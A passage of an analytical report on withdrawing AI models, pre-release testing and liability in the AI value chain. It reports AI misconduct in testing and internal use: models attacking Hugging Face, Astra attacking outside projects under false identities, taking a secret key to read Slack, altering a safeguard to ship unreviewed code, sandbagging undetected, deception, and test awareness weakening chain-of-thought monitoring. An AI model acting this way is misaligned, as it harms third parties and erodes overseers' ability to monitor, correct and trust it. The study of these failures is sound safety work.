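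The main remedy is to have a substitute ready. O'Brien, Ee and Williams want developers and customers to agree in advance on what will replace a model in an emergency, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or people. They also suggest that contracts should let the developer suspend a dangerous model, because a developer obliged to keep the service running might restore the model too soon. The suspension of Fable 5 was less disruptive than it might have been because Anthropic's other models kept working. A business could switch to one the same evening, although it might get worse results.

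Private users can depend on a model too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people protested, and some said they had lost a friend. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite renewed protests and petitions. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

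OpenAI described both removals as moves to better models, not as a response to danger. GPT-4o stayed in use for six months after the company first tried to retire it, and the Raine family filed its lawsuit during that time. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to a different model, a partial repair that left GPT-4o in place. Users' protests are poor evidence that a model is safe, because the people most attached to a chatbot may include those it harms most. But the protests strongly suggest that withdrawing a model abruptly will hurt people, so a developer should plan how to support them.

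### Copies that nobody can recall

O'Brien, Ee and Williams excluded open-source models from their plan because developers cannot enforce most of these restrictions on them. Even if the developer and the hosting platforms delete the original, downloaded copies still work, as they did after Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5.

People also modify their copies. One person compresses the model to fit on a laptop, another fine-tunes it for medical notes, and a third merges it with another model and renames the result. A correction to the original doesn't reach any of these versions. To get the correction, the software firm would have to download the corrected model, repeat its fine-tuning and test the assistant again. This won't happen if the firm has gone out of business, or if the copy belongs to a criminal who prefers the uncorrected model.

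In September 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba said that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 600 million times and made over 170,000 modified versions. These figures overstate the number of users, because automatic systems download the same file repeatedly and many of the modified versions probably have no users. But if all the modified versions had inherited a fault, 1,700 would still have it even after the makers of 99% of them installed a correction.

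Chinese open-weight models are now common in American products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China investigated this for seven months and published a joint report in November. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. Much of this use is hard to track because a company can buy a product without knowing which model is inside it.

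Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the report warns that removing these models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The report's foreword bases this on telecoms equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to replace. The foreword also says that replacing modified versions of AI models "can take months of work". Both estimates could be right. One company might replace a model in a few months, while the whole country could take years because nobody has a list of the products that contain one.

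Replacing a model should be easier than replacing equipment on thousands of phone masts. A firm that uses a model through a standard API may need to change only a few lines of code, although it still has to test the result. Replacement is harder if the firm has fine-tuned the model on its own data or built it into a machine. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how open models make it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics networks and robots, which suggests that these harder cases will become more common.

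A few remaining copies of a model are enough to keep a dangerous ability available. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The model was about as good at this as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations five months earlier. According to the Committee, anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. The Committee also cites press reports that an attacker used a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, to break into several large South Korean banks that autumn. Withdrawing a hosted model with such an ability may only delay attackers until an open-weight model catches up.

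Open-weight models are also attractive partly because nobody can recall them. A hospital that runs its own copy cannot lose it overnight because of a government order or a developer's business plan, as Fable 5's customers did. If the model confuses two drug names, the hospital or its software firm can fine-tune the copy without waiting for anyone. A capable firm may therefore fix ordinary mistakes in an open-weight model sooner than a developer would fix them in a hosted one. Firms without that expertise depend on someone else to publish a correction and tell them about it.

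### Abilities that survive in other models

Some of a hosted model's abilities can remain in use after it is withdrawn, even if nobody gets its weights. Another company can send the model many questions and train its own model on the answers. This is distillation, the same process Lee and colleagues used for unlearning. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The other company still needs to start with a fairly good model, but it avoids much of the work of finding out how to improve that model.

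American companies distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling models without permission. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts and hidden their location to collect answers from leading American models. The Committee thinks much of China's apparent progress depends on this. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters in November 2026 that distillation was only one of several factors.

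In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a distilled model learned what appeared in the original model's answers and very little of what those answers left out. If that is also true of larger models, a filter that stops a hosted model from helping with biological weapons also keeps that help out of distilled copies, at least until someone gets past the filter. Filters do much less to prevent the copying of ordinary skills such as programming, because a developer cannot sell those skills to customers while hiding them from competitors. If the skills turn out to be dangerous and the developer withdraws the model, a competitor's open-weight model may already have them.

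### Which faults last, and why

The times in the table are rough. They start when someone notices the fault, which may be long after it first did harm.

| Fault | Hosted model | Copies of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One customer misuses the model | Minutes to hours: close the account | The developer can do nothing |
| An update makes the model worse | About a day: restore the old version | Users can go back to the old version if they kept it |
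| Someone finds a way around a safeguard | Days to weeks: add a filter, which blocks some harmless requests | Users can remove any new safeguard |
| The model confuses two drug names | Days to weeks: add a check or train the model further | Each firm has to repair its own version |
| The weights contain dangerous knowledge | Days to weeks to hide it; months to remove it, unless the developer prepared a compartment | Never in copies whose owners want to keep it |
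| The model has already given someone dangerous information | Never | Never |

Scale is the weakest of the three reasons that supporters of early checks often give for the slow repair of large models, the others being wide reach and cost. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day, and one new filter covered every user of Fable 5. Reach matters mainly because more people are harmed while they wait for a repair, and more people depend on the model if the developer withdraws it. Cost explains why developers hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

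Some faults are permanent because a developer cannot fully recall an open-weight model if even one user refuses to delete it. This is as true of a cheap model with 50 users as it is of a famous one. Publishing the weights is therefore the decision that most limits later repair. A developer can delay publication while it studies how people use a hosted version, but it cannot reverse it.

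## Can the dangers be found before release?

Tests can find some serious dangers before release, but not always in time to prevent harm. OpenAI's tests in 2026 showed that one of its models could break into well-protected computers, and led the company to cancel the release of another. But in July, its models attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### What each method can establish

A capability test checks whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers might give it 20 programs with security flaws and count how many it can break into. A single success proves that the model has the ability. If the model fails all 20, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor instructions, allowed too few attempts or left out a tool that a criminal would add. The model may also have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

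Red-teaming tests a model's safeguards by attacking them. A successful attack proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but attackers who fail may simply have missed a bypass in the time they had. The bypass that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 was discovered within days of the model's release.

More trials help when failures happen at random. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent trials is:

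1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. But this applies only to situations like the ones they tested, and more trials of the same kind will not reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for.

Outside auditors use the same methods but don't have a product to sell. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested one of OpenAI's models in the weeks before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that OpenAI supplied several versions, including one without the model's usual filters. An early version without the filters rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, although previous models had refused them. The complete product refused every time, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the problem.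 After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

The audit therefore restored a second layer of protection, which would matter if someone later got past the filters. SecureBio could find the gap only because OpenAI let it test the layers separately. It had 15 working days from first access to final report, fewer than the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice suggests. OpenAI released the model four days after the report.

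### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's own safety policy. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that, before it had proof that the model was dangerous, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

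Within weeks, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best public model at the time, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In a test led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the critical level.

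OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, followed soon after by paying customers. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

In cyber tests that used a fixed set of attacks to try to get round the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. This comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models, so the company expected those models to do worse. However, half the attacks came from a program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which is some evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks.

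An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. The real figure should be lower, because OpenAI's products have filters outside the model and the company can close suspicious accounts.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would overstep its instructions when no criminal was encouraging it to. The table gives the share of trials in which each model misbehaved. Most of these tests were designed to provoke misbehavior, so the rates don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

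| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked its action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused harm in simulated office work, with the default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

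Astra did better on every test, but OpenAI later added a warning that a score of zero does not prove the model will respect every boundary. Astra never attacked the planted target in one test, but it did attack outsiders when the UK government's AI Security Institute gave it difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 trials (12%), for instance by inventing false identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the Institute does not yet know whether it would attack real projects.

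Astra had also become harder to monitor. Models of this type write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI uses another model to check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's, and Astra can do more without writing down any reasoning. When OpenAI told it to underperform in tests without being detected, it succeeded. According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI admits that if the model tried this on its own initiative, "we would likely be unable to catch it", and Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is "very worried" that Astra already does this on safety tasks it dislikes.

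OpenAI released the model anyway, because it considers good behaviour the main protection and monitoring an additional one. But the company also used the chain of thought to judge some of Astra's behaviour. In a simulation of OpenAI staff's coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or it may have left fewer signs in its reasoning. The first explanation is more convincing for actions such as deleting files, which leave other traces, than for deception.

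*GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that several of OpenAI's conclusions go beyond its evidence. One is that Astra cannot hide its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI had found no sign of this, but that is weaker evidence that Astra lacks the ability than a successful attack is that a model can hack.

### Models that recognise tests

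A test is a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It correctly identified 98.9–100% of the records from ordinary tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

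A model that recognises a test may still behave normally. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, separates recognising a test from changing behaviour because of it. Testers often have no reliable way to tell whether recognising a test has changed a model's behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that declined to give any verdict on another leading model because the model recognised tests so often.

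Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a different developer, warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* provides some support for this. A simple program that read the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in all of them, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program may have picked up differences in writing style, so this does not prove that the models recognised the tests, but they had the information needed to do so.

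### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to make tests more realistic by using real conversations. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. The share of bad replies served as a forecast of the share after release. Once the model was released, the team checked real replies in the same way to test the forecast. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

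For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The method's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

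One forecast was much less accurate. Starting with GPT-5.1, the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, a behavior called "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the test software and the real product, which engineers may be able to correct.

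The replays also did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. This is partly because many rates hardly changed. But the replays gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 problems whose rates changed substantially. This is still a useful result, because a developer most needs a warning when something changes.

The sample left out business customers and software that uses OpenAI's API, so it would not have included a hospital's note-writing assistant. Replaying conversations is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic in one of every 10 million conversations, a million replays would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. If 1.2 billion users each had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 120 times a week.

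AI agents are harder to replay than chatbots because each step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed. Letting an untested agent use the real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools when it replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra. A judge model mistook the imitation for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

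Independent researchers don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and they were right 64% of the time. That is better than chance but much less useful than recent data, so outsiders who want good forecasts still depend on the developer.

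### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

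Tests are good at finding faults like these if they are common. A model that misreports its work in one in 100 tasks will probably do so many times in a few thousand trials, even if it recognises some of the tests and behaves better in those.

The case also shows that a developer will sometimes cancel a release even after paying for the training. OpenAI was in a good position to cancel because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and GPT-6.2 Astra was ready seven weeks later. A company with no other model to sell might have found the risk acceptable. Voluntary commitments can also change. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it dropped the promise in February 2026. The company argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on.

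Cancelling a release keeps a model away from customers, but does not by itself make it safe for the company's own staff to use or test. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company too.

### Harm during testing and internal use

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model that took part alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the intrusion, but they refused, so it turned to a Chinese open model.

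OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the models were more dangerous in the test than they would have been in those products. Testers often have to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the tests that reveal the most also need the strongest containment.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It isolated its test environments better and began to monitor all of Astra's tool use, with people on call who could stop it. It also encrypted Astra's weights. New models of this kind must now pass behavioural tests before employees can use them as coding agents, and then go through a period of restricted use. In effect, OpenAI has moved some of its release checks forward to the start of internal use.

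Internal use can cause harm even without an attack on another company. In one of OpenAI's replays, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it, without asking, to read messages on Slack, the company's chat system. In another, it altered a safeguard so that it could put unreviewed code into a live product. OpenAI counted 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in the 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%. The rate is low, but if a company's staff gave the model 100,000 such tasks a day, it would produce about 63 flagged cases daily.

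### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who sees only the finished model, days before release, cannot prevent harm of this kind. In late 2026 two developers began to give outsiders earlier access. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic compared them to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them.

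OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Evaluators with this access could watch how employees use a model, see which tests the developer chose not to run, and return to a suspicious result after the release. Apollo's three days with Astra left little time for any of that. It is too early to tell whether these arrangements prevent harm. They also depend on the developer's consent, and an evaluator that wants its access renewed may hesitate to publish something very damaging. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for a regulator, so a bank cannot simply end their access.

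### What 76 experts thought would work

A survey provides some of the broadest support for outside audits. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take, which the team drew from earlier research and refined at a workshop. The experts came from AI safety and fields such as critical infrastructure, democratic processes and discrimination. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, help with weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they would combine.

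Eight measures did well both in these combinations and in the ratings. Each range below shows the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of the developer's testing methods | 63–83% |
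| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk committees and similar internal structures | 59–79% |
| Limits set by outsiders that trigger a halt | 51–78% |
| Filters on requests and answers | 51–84% |

The experts gave their highest rating to incident reporting, which works mainly after something has gone wrong, so they were not choosing early checks over later ones.

Expert opinion is weak evidence that any of these measures works. Survey respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it, which are the conditions most likely to fail in practice. They also rated whether they agreed that a measure would reduce a risk, not by how much, so a measure that prevents 1% of accidents could get the same rating as one that prevents half. Only six of the experts (7.9%) worked in industry, where they might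 have seen such measures fail.

The experts also had little experience to draw on, because most of these measures were new or untried in 2024. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable models. To measure the effect of audits, researchers would need to repeat something like SecureBio's before-and-after comparison for many models and follow up after release.

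### What early tests catch and what they miss

Testing before release is most reliable for highly dangerous abilities that experts can define in advance, such as breaking into a well-protected browser. Developers can also find common bad behavior, including deception, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A modest number of trials can reveal both kinds of danger because they appear often enough or clearly enough.

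Rare failures are more likely to appear in use because users have far more conversations than testers can simulate. New ways around a safeguard often appear then too, since many more people are looking for them. Real-world use also often reveals faults that depend on the setting, such as mixing up two drug names on a noisy ward, and effects that build up over months, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

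If a model can deliberately hide what it is doing from the people who test it, it may also be able to hide it from the people who monitor it after release. OpenAI's finding that Astra is harder to monitor is therefore a problem for checks both before and after release.

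## Which company in the chain is best placed to prevent harm?

When a hospital's AI note-writing assistant puts a wrong dose in a patient's record, the company best placed to prevent the error depends on the cause. It is usually the developer if the base model tends to invent doses, the software firm if it introduced the error by fine-tuning the model, and the hospital if doctors sign drafts without reading them. But it can be hard to tell these cases apart, and a rule for one company can change how much care the others take.

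### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

A common principle places the duty to prevent a harm on whoever can do so at the lowest cost, whom legal economists call the "least-cost avoider". Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, use this principle to justify duties for developers of general-purpose models. A developer can correct a fault at its source, so that a thousand downstream companies don't each have to deal with it.

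The strength of this argument depends on how many companies need the correction. Suppose a developer could spend $3 million to stop its model from inventing doses in medical notes, or each software firm using the model for those notes could spend $40,000 on a program to catch them. With 500 such firms, the programs would cost $20 million in total, so the developer should act. With only 50, they would cost $2 million, and it would be cheaper to leave the problem to the firms.

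Lawmakers rarely know these costs. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four criteria that are easier to apply:

- control: who decides how the relevant part of the system works
- foreseeability: who could have expected the harm
- benefit: who profits from the system
- capability: who has the skills, money and access to prevent the harm

The benefit criterion is mostly about fairness. For example, a bank that saves money by automating credit decisions should spend some of the savings on checking those decisions. The other three criteria better indicate which company can prevent a harm.

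In the first of three possible faults, the doctor never mentions a dose and the assistant fills in a plausible one, because the base model tends to invent missing details. The developer controls the training, knows that its models invent facts, and has the researchers to make this happen less often. The software firm can still add a simple check, such as highlighting any dose that does not appear in the transcript.

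In the second case, the base model handles doses well, but the firm fine-tuned it on old notes from a clinic that recorded a children's medicine in millilitres. The assistant now confuses millilitres with milligrams. The firm chose those notes and could have asked a pharmacist to review them, while the developer may never have seen them.

In the third case, the hospital gives doctors so little time that they sign drafts unread. Only the hospital can change their schedules. The software firm can help by making doctors confirm each dose separately, but it cannot make them think about the dose.

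Control is a harder criterion to apply to open-weight models. According to Teichmann, their developers have lighter duties because they lose control once anyone can download the weights. That is a good reason not to make developers monitor every copy, but it does little to justify excusing them from testing a model before release, since they have full control when they decide to publish.

The company with the legal duties also isn't always the one that knows how the system was built. *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) describes seven types of value chain, from one company that builds and uses its own AI to chains of three or more companies. In one type, a contractor builds a system to order. Under the draft Act, the client, not the contractor, counted as the provider, which gave companies a reason to sell their work as a service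 and avoid the provider's duties. A hospital that commissioned its own assistant this way would have been responsible for the millilitre error, although only the contractor knew what was in the training notes. Engler and Renda thought the client and contractor might have to carry out the legal checks together.

They also wanted the Act to discourage high-risk products in which a vendor sells the code for training a model without the data or a trained model. A hospital that bought such a product would have to train the model on its own records, using code it did not write.

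### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Even if a regulator correctly identifies who can prevent a harm, the other companies may respond to the rule by doing less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with a mathematical model of a regulator, a developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's AI. They act in this order:

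1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the AI to a certain level of safety.
4. The specialist adds more safety, or leaves it as it is.
5. The product earns revenue, which is higher if the product is safer.

Either company can also walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

In a simple version, the revenue equals the total safety and each company gets half. If the developer contributes *x* and the specialist contributes *y*, their profits are:

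developer's profit = ½(*x* + *y*) − *x*²

specialist's profit = ½(*x* + *y*) − *y*²

The squared terms are the costs, which rise faster as a company contributes more. With no rule, each company does best by contributing 0.25, so total safety is 0.5. The table shows the results under different rules if the companies keep sharing the revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
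|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| The specialist's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| The developer's model must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| The model must reach 0.5 and the product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, the developer knows that the law will make the specialist reach 0.49 whatever the developer does. The developer therefore does no safety work, which saves the whole cost of that work and loses only a tiny amount of revenue. The specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit, and the product is slightly less safe than with no rule.

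With these formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would reduce it by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A minimum above 0.5 cannot make the product less safe than it was without a rule. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate their revenue shares after the regulator announces the 0.49 rule. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue, the specialist only breaks even, and safety is still 0.49.

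In the last row, both companies earn more than they did without a rule. They could not have reached this result with an informal agreement, because once the developer had contributed 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by contributing 0.25 than by keeping its promise. A law that binds both companies removes this incentive. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

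The result relies heavily on the assumption that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. That is realistic for invented doses, which a software firm can catch with its own program. It is much less realistic for dangerous knowledge in a hosted model, because the software firm cannot change the model's weights. If the specialist could not make up for the developer's omissions, it would not use the model, and a developer that had neglected safety would earn nothing.

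The model also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, that companies always obey the rule, and that there is only one developer. With several developers, the software firm could switch to a more careful one, if it could tell which one was more careful. Laufer and colleagues support their argument with proofs and about 50,000 simulated cases, but have no data from real companies.

The EU's rules for high-risk products are similarly lopsided. They place most safety requirements on the firm that sells the product and few on the developer of the model inside it, unless the model has systemic risk. According to this theory, the arrangement is harmful only if the requirements for the firm are weak, and a strict standard for the firm would still improve safety.

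### When the doctor should pay and when the developer should

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask a similar question about liability. Their model has a developer and an expert, such as a doctor who is considering a risky treatment. The events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides, in secret, how much to spend on making its AI more accurate, and sets a price.
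2. The doctor sees the price, guesses how accurate the AI is and decides whether to buy it.
3. The AI recommends for or against the treatment. Its answer is correct if it is working reliably, and no better than a coin toss if it is hallucinating.
4. The doctor can spend time checking the answer, which reveals some of the hallucinations.
5. The doctor chooses a treatment, and if it harms the patient, either the doctor or the developer pays.

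If the doctor always pays for the harm, the doctor checks the AI exactly when checking is worth the time. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it does not pay for the harm and buyers who cannot see an improvement will not pay more for it.

If the developer pays for any harm that results when a doctor follows the AI's advice, the developer has a reason to improve the AI, but the doctor usually has too little reason to check the advice. A doctor who cares a lot about reputation may instead check too much or refuse to use the AI at all.

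Whether it is better to make the doctor or the developer pay for harm depends on how good the AI already is. Making the doctor pay can be better only if it leads the doctor to check the AI's output, which happens when the AI is good enough to be useful but still makes many mistakes. Once the AI is accurate enough that checking is no longer worthwhile, it is better to make the developer pay, because this leads the developer to improve the AI further.

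In one of the paper's numerical examples, the treatment is worth 4 to the doctor but does 20 of harm to 30% of patients, and the doctor loses 4 in reputation when it goes wrong. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Making the doctor pay for the harm gives the better result when the AI is reliable between about 14% and 65% of the time, and making the developer pay is better above that. An unreliable answer is still right half the time, so an AI that is reliable 65% of the time is right in about 83% of cases. This suggests that the law may need to change as models improve.

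A more accurate AI can also let more errors through for a while. Suppose an AI assistant gets the dose wrong in one of every 500 notes and doctors miss one in ten of these errors, so one note in 5,000 ends up with a wrong dose. If a new version halves the errors but doctors trust it more and miss three in ten, the rate rises to about one in 3,300. De Chiara and colleagues find a similar effect among developers, who may spend less on accuracy when experts get better at checking.

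The most important assumption is that buyers cannot see how much the developer has done to make the AI accurate. If they could, making the doctor pay would lead to the right amount of both checking and investment, because the developer could charge more for a more accurate product. In practice, buyers can see some of this work. A hospital can try two assistants on its own recordings and pay more for the better one, but it may not notice an improvement in very rare errors. Publishing good test results therefore strengthens the case for making the hospital responsible.

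De Chiara and colleagues also assume that there is only one developer and that whoever is liable can pay in full. Shavell's work on liability shows that the answer can change if the liable party can't pay in full.

One compromise is to make the developer pay if the doctor checked the AI's answer, and the doctor pay if not. This can preserve both incentives when the AI is moderately accurate. But it can also lead doctors to check answers just to protect themselves, and a court has to be able to establish what they did. The assistant's logs could show that a doctor kept a draft open for 40 seconds, but not whether the doctor compared the dose with the prescription.

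### When a company that changes a model becomes its developer

Both of these models assume that everyone knows who the developer is, but fine-tuning makes this less clear. The EU's AI Act does not specify how much a company can change a general-purpose model before taking on the duties of a model provider. The European Commission tried to settle this with guidelines in 2025, which the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under these guidelines, a company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the change used more than a third as much computing power as the model's original training.

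If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A software firm that fine-tunes the model with 10²² operations uses a thousandth of that. For a model with 400 billion weights, 10²² operations are enough to train on about 4 billion tokens, or 4 million medical notes of 1,000 tokens each. The firm would need more than 4 billion notes to reach the threshold.

Very few companies will therefore exceed the threshold through ordinary fine-tuning. Large-scale reinforcement learning could exceed it, because training after the first round may have taken 40% of all the computing power used to train OpenAI's o1, according to an estimate that Hacker and Holweg cite. It is also unclear whether several small changes count together, so Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

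A company above the threshold must meet the usual documentation and copyright duties for its modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the company must also meet the stricter duties for such models.

The guidelines do not say who is responsible for a change that falls below the threshold. Orrick thinks they imply that the original developer is, even if it had nothing to do with the change, unless the company that modified the model sells it under its own name. This would make the company that knows least about the millilitre error responsible for it. The developer could also struggle to keep the model's documentation accurate, since it may not know what data the software firm added.

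### Whether small changes can matter as much as large ones

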